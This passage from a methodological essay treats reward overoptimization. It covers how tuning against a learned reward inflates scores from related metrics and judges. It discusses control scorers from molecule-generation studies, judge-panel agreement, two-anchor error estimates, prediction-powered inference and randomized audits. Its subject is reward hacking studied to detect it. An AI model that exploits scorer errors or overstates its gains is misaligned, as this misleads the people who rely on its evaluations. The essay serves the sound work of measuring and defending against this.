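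The recheck makes ImageNet's class labels an unlikely explanation for the gain. It does not rule out an error from ImageNet's photographs, because SwAV was also trained on them. Muckley and colleagues also warn that a better FID does not guarantee that people would prefer the pictures.

A gain may disappear under the new metric because it was inflated or because the new metric is too inaccurate to detect it, as chrF often is in translation. To tell which, a developer can use the new metric to score an improvement that no metric influenced, such as the step from a small untuned model to a larger one. If the new metric detects this improvement but not the tuned model's, there is good reason to suspect that the tuned model's gain was inflated.

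### Training control scorers

Changing the metric usually changes several things at once, whereas a control scorer is a copy of the reward that differs from it in one known respect. The idea comes from drug discovery, where a generator proposes molecules and the reward model predicts whether each will act on a given protein. The summary of *Molecular assays simulator to unravel predictors hacking in goal directed molecular generations* (2023) attributes many of the generated molecules that turn out inactive in the laboratory to overoptimization of the predicted scores.

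Renz and colleagues (2019), in *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, split each of three datasets into halves with the same share of active molecules. They trained the reward model and a "model control" on the first half, using different random seeds, and a "data control" on the second half. All three models were random forests, which are collections of decision trees, and each model's score was the share of its trees that predicted activity. They then used three methods to search for molecules with a high reward.

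The running example shows what the two controls can separate. Suppose that half of the variance of the reward's own error comes from the random seed and half from the particular training sample. Under best-of-16, the gains are:

| Score | What it shares with the reward's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Everything | 2.50 |
| Model control | Errors from the training sample and errors common to all three scorers | 2.19 |
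| Data control | Only errors common to all three scorers | 1.87 |
| Quality | Nothing | 1.25 |

The drop in gain from the reward to the model control is due to the seed, and the further drop to the data control is due to the sample. The remaining 0.62 comes from errors that all three scorers make, which neither control can detect.

In the molecule experiments, both control scores lagged behind the reward as it rose, and in some runs they fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the search exploited errors specific to the model and its data, and suggested stopping it when the control scores stop rising.

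In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) questioned this conclusion. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, added close chemical relatives of those molecules, and found that the scorers disagreed before any optimization. For one protein, EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest rewards (0.5 to 0.6) had data-control scores below 0.2. The EGFR dataset had only 40 active molecules among 842, so each half contained about 20 of them.

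Langevin and colleagues then used the held-out molecules to predict the control scores at each reward level. During the search, the control scores never fell below the predicted range. In the running example, the data control should likewise rise by only 0.75 for each unit of reward, even if selection leaves the relation between them unchanged. Developers should therefore compare a control score with this prediction, not with the reward. If the control score lagged the reward by more than predicted, that would show that tuning had changed the relation between them. But even the predicted gap means that the reward overstates the gain, so the dispute is mainly about the cause of the overstatement.

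In a second experiment, Langevin and colleagues built scorers that agreed better from the start. For one protein they used larger forests with less detailed trees, and for another they matched similar molecules across the two halves. They also began the search from held-out molecules that resembled the training data. The reward and both controls now rose almost together, but one search method produced molecules with repeated nitrogen rings and long chains containing sulfur–sulfur bonds, which no chemist would consider as drugs. The scorers' agreement could not reveal this fault because they had all learned only to predict activity, from the same data source and the same coded list of molecular fragments.

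The nearest counterpart among language models is Eisenstein and colleagues' comparison of pretraining runs, but it had no data control because all the reward models learned from the same preference labels. Yang and colleagues compared two image rewards that had different backbones but the same preference data.

A full set of scorers for an image reward would include one trained with a new seed, one trained on labels from other people, and one built on a different backbone. The developer should split the labels by annotator, because a random split would put the same people's habits into both halves. Training these scorers takes little compute for a reward like PickScore, but the larger drawback is that each scorer learns from less data. A developer can limit this by using the scorers trained on half the labels only to measure the errors, then training the final reward on all the labels.

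### Why agreement among scorers is weak evidence

If several reward models or judges are already available, it is tempting to use their agreement as a check. But as the second section explained, judges also agree more when they share more of their errors. Suppose the four judges on a panel share an error c, and each also has an error u of its own. By Afrin and Shihab's formulas, the average score then has an error variance of Var(c) + Var(u)/4, while the expected disagreement (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean) is ¾ of Var(u). Two panels show how misleading disagreement can be:

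| Panel | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related judges | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.075 | 0.525 |
| Less related judges | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.300 |

The second panel disagrees ten times as much but has the more accurate average, so a developer who trusted the panel with more agreement would choose the wrong one. Discarding outputs on which judges disagree has a similar problem, because it keeps the outputs that all the judges get wrong in the same way.

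Disagreement between the judges is more useful as a warning. If it grows during tuning, the outputs have probably moved into a region where the judges extrapolate differently, and the reward's own errors are likely growing. The shared error may still be large even if disagreement stays low.

Afrin and Shihab also tested whether disagreement can guide the choice of training data. They tuned a small language model on prompts where its judges disagreed, and compared it with a copy tuned on random prompts. In three pairs of runs, an outside judge scored the first model higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the result is inconclusive.

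Afrin and Shihab also compared the plain average with five more elaborate ways of combining judges on mathematics problems, including taking the lowest score, penalizing disagreement, and weighting by estimated covariance. None chose correct answers reliably more often than the plain average. However, the best single judge overstated the quality of its selections more than the plain average did, so a panel can be worth the extra scoring pass that each added judge requires.

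### Two anchors of different kinds

To measure a common error, a developer needs an anchor, but anchors have errors too. Call the anchor P = Q + η, where η is its error. Measuring both the reward and the metric against the same anchor gives

R − P = C + A − η

M − P = C + B − η

If all the errors are independent, the covariance of these two differences is Var(C) + Var(η). In the running example, Var(C) is 0.5, so an anchor with an error variance of 1 would make the variance of the shared error look three times as large as it is. Two metrics with no shared error would also seem to have one, because the covariance would still be Var(η).

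Afrin and Shihab solve this problem for the error of a judge panel by using two anchors, and the same argument works for the error that a reward and a metric share. Subtract P₁ from the reward and P₂ from the metric. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of everything else,

Cov(R − P₁, M − P₂) = Var(C)

The anchors' noise no longer matters on average. A developer would take two outputs for each prompt, compute the difference between them in R − P₁ and in M − P₂, and multiply the two differences. Half the average product estimates Var(C), and differences between prompts cancel out. All four measurements have to be on the same scale.

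In Afrin and Shihab's simulation, the true error variance was 0.625. A single anchor with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.626, and two such anchors gave 0.623.

The independence assumption is harder to satisfy outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models built on language models from different companies to see whether they could serve as anchors. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics, where exact answers were available, but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no exact check exists. At least one of the models was therefore a poor measure of quality on the open-ended prompts. Programming tests were uninformative because the small generator passed none of them.

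If both anchors contain the shared error C, it cancels from both differences, and the method wrongly estimates the shared error as zero. This could happen if both anchors were groups of people who glance at pictures and like vivid color. An exact check and a careful human rating are a better pair than two groups of raters or two language models, because they are less likely to make the same mistake.

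Precise guarantees also require a lot of data. On mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab calculated an upper limit on the panel's error variance that requires few assumptions about the scores. With 80 pairs of answers, the typical estimate was 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, so the limit was useless. They calculate that a useful limit would require roughly 100,000 pairs. An ordinary estimate with an approximate interval would need far fewer, but it could miss rare, large errors.

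### Combining a human-rated sample with the metric

Often the developer doesn't need to know the size of the shared error, only how good the tuned model is. People can rate a random sample of its outputs while the metric scores many more. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, combines the two. Ji, Lei and Zrnic (2026), in *Predictions as Surrogates*, show that it is closely related to older methods for surrogate outcomes in medicine and economics. For an average, the estimate is

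(1/N) Σ Mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Hⱼ − Mⱼ)

The first sum runs over N outputs that only the metric has scored. The second runs over n outputs that people have also rated, where H is the human rating. The second term measures how much the metric overstates or understates quality, and adding it corrects the first term.

Suppose an LLM judge passes or fails 10,000 outputs from each of two models, and people accept or reject another 400 from each:

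| | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes, unrated outputs | 68% | 78% |
| Judge passes, rated outputs | 67% | 79% |
| People accept, rated outputs | 64% | 70% |
| Combined estimate | 65% | 69% |

For the tuned model, the judge's pass rate is nine points too high on the rated outputs, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 9 = 69%. Correcting both models' pass rates reduces the measured gain from 10 points to 4.

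The squared standard error for each model is Var(M)/N + Var(H − M)/n. Suppose the judge wrongly passes 11% of the tuned model's outputs and wrongly fails 2%. The standard error of the 69% estimate is then 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 from the human ratings alone, so adding the judge to the 400 human ratings gives about the same precision as 650 human ratings would. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of the untuned model's outputs and wrongly fails 2%, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.5 to 8.5 points. The judge inflates the gain by an estimated 6 points, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 10.3. The developer can therefore conclude that the judge overstates the gain, but can't yet conclude that tuning helped.

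A shared error does not bias this estimate, because the rated sample corrects the metric's average error whatever its cause. A bad metric only makes the estimate less precise. A standard refinement multiplies the metric by a factor chosen from the data, which is near zero if the metric is only weakly related to human ratings. Ji and colleagues extend this by first learning how human ratings depend on the metric and other known features. In large samples, their method is at least as precise as using the human ratings alone.

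The correction can be no more accurate than the human ratings, and it requires people to rate a random sample of the outputs being evaluated. A correction measured on the untuned model would be wrong here by six points, so every new tuned model needs its own sample. Afrin and Shihab cite a proof by Florian Dorner and colleagues that corrections of this kind can at most halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates.

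### Randomized audits once a metric decides releases

A metric is no longer held out once a company uses it to choose which model to release. If a team tunes sixteen versions and ships the one with the highest score, it is running best-of-16 on the metric. The metric's own error then inflates the average gain, which it did not do when only the reward guided selection.

The company also loses the evidence it would need to notice this, because changes that ship untested produce no user data. The tests it still runs, on uncertain changes, can look the same as before even if high-scoring changes no longer help users. Schultzberg therefore recommends testing a random share of the high-scoring changes and, if necessary, some changes the company would have dropped. If engineers instead audit only the changes they are worried about, the results won't represent the rest.

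Suppose the company wants at most 10% of the changes it ships to be harmful, and has audited 20 of them. If the true rate is 10%, the chance of finding five or more harmful changes is about 4%, so five is a reasonable alarm. If the rate has risen to 30%, the alarm goes off 76% of the time. (This assumes that each test correctly shows whether the change was harmful.)

Collecting 20 audits can take a long time. In Schultzberg's example, only 14% of changes score well enough to ship untested, so a company that makes 200 changes a year would ship 28 this way. If it audited a quarter of them, it would take almost three years to reach 20 audits. Small companies would have to audit most of the changes they ship untested, which removes much of the saving from using the metric.

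Audits can detect a shared error that grows over time, whatever its source, if the user test measures something outside the related models. They are poor at finding the cause, because a change in users or in the product could also break the relation. The WMT organizers could have used the same idea in 2025 by having people rate a few randomly chosen systems that AutoRank had excluded.

### A protocol for one tuned model

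These designs can be combined into a procedure for evaluating a single model. Before tuning, the developer records the origins of the reward and of each metric: weights, backbone, training data, preference labels and any teacher model. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2026) proposes a similar document for medical benchmarks, called a BenchmarkCard. The benchmark's designers fill it in once, and anyone who wants to use the benchmark checks which of the assumptions hold in their own setting. The paper distinguishes assumptions that can be tested with conversation data from those that require data on outcomes. Similarly, a developer can learn from records that two models share a backbone, but needs an anchor to measure how much the shared backbone inflates the score.

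The developer also chooses the main metric before tuning. A developer who computes eight metrics afterwards and reports only those that rose has selected a favorable result, even if none of the eight is connected to the reward. Other metrics are still useful as checks if the developer reports all of them.

During tuning, the developer saves the model at several strengths, including the untuned starting point. For best-of-n, strength is n. For training, it could be the number of steps or the KL divergence from the original model. People rate a random sample of outputs at each strength, without knowing which version produced them, and the developer plots their ratings and the metric on the same graph. In the running example, the graph would show the metric rising further above quality as n grows. It can also show where quality peaks, which a single comparison at the end would miss. Collecting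 400 ratings at each of four strengths would take 1,600 in total.

The developer has to state in advance what will count as inflation. A pass/fail judge that is equally accurate on tuned and untuned outputs can only make the true gain look smaller, so a measured gain above the human-rated gain means that the judge's accuracy differs between the two sets of outputs. The developer could declare the metric inflated if the whole 95% interval for the measured gain minus the human-rated gain lies above zero, and claim an improvement only if the whole interval for the corrected gain is also above zero. Under these rules, the metric is inflated for the model in the table above, and no improvement is proven.

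When a metric uses a different scale from the human ratings, the developer needs to know how many metric points correspond to one point of human rating. Comparing two untuned models can provide this rate, much as Pombal and colleagues used two sizes of the same translation model. The tuned model's metric gain is inflated if it is larger than this rate predicts from the change in human ratings.

Medicine has a reporting standard for a similar purpose. In 2024, Anthony Manyara and colleagues published CONSORT-Surrogate, an extension of the CONSORT checklist that many journals require for randomized trials. It covers trials whose main outcome is a surrogate. Under the extension, authors identify the outcome as a surrogate, explain why they used it, cite evidence that it is valid for the treatment and patients in question, and discuss what the result implies for the outcome that matters to patients.

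The reporting standard for trials can also be applied to AI. An author who reports a rise in HPSv2 would say that the score stands in for human preference, and would cite evidence from models tuned in a similar way, not just HPSv2's accuracy on ordinary pictures. The AI protocol also needs an item on how the reward and the metric are related, which trial reports seldom need because a drug and the instrument that measures its effect rarely have a common origin. The protocol requires new measurements too, whereas a trial can meet the reporting standard without measuring the true endpoint.

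### Objections to relying on human ratings

The usual objection to collecting human ratings is cost. A group that can build a reward can usually afford the 1,600 ratings in the example, but a small team that tunes on someone else's reward may not. Small gains, like the one Kim and Mills measured, take even more ratings to confirm. A team that can't pay for them can still report that the metric rose, but it has no good evidence that people would notice the difference.

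Human ratings are also noisy. In Wu and colleagues' data, two people agreed on 78.1% of pairs. If every pair has one better picture and both people err independently at the same rate, that rate is about 12.5%. A model that is truly better on 60% of prompts would then win about 57.5% of human comparisons. Detecting this smaller lead takes almost 80% more ratings, but the direction of the result stays the same. The noise also makes human-rated gains look too small, which could make an accurate metric seem inflated. Collecting several ratings per output reduces this problem, as does measuring the exchange rate with the same kind of raters.

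The most serious objection is that raters may be swayed by surface appeal, because collecting more ratings doesn't fix this. If the reward was trained on labels from people who only glanced at the pictures, other people who only glance at them may repeat the same errors. Casual raters might also miss the hidden drift that Han and colleagues describe. But Han and colleagues accept that moving away from the original generator's pictures can be an improvement if that generator was weak, so raters who like the new pictures are not necessarily wrong.

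Whether human raters expose a shared error depends partly on their task. Kovacs and colleagues had people mark specific errors in translations and found that accuracy had fallen while style had improved. For pictures, raters could count limbs, check for each requested object, or look at the image at full size for a minimum time. The raters should not be the people who labeled the reward's training data. An exact check, where one exists, is better still because appearance does not affect its result.

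Even careful ratings are only a surrogate if the goal is to measure what happens to users. Raman and colleagues reanalyzed a trial in which language models identified 95% of medical conditions from complete descriptions written by doctors. Accuracy fell to 83% with single questions written by patients and to 64% in longer conversations. When patients used the models' help and gave the final answer themselves, they were right 34% of the time. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the comparisons, but the last 30 points were lost between the model's answer and the patient's decision, so rating only the model's answers would have missed that loss.
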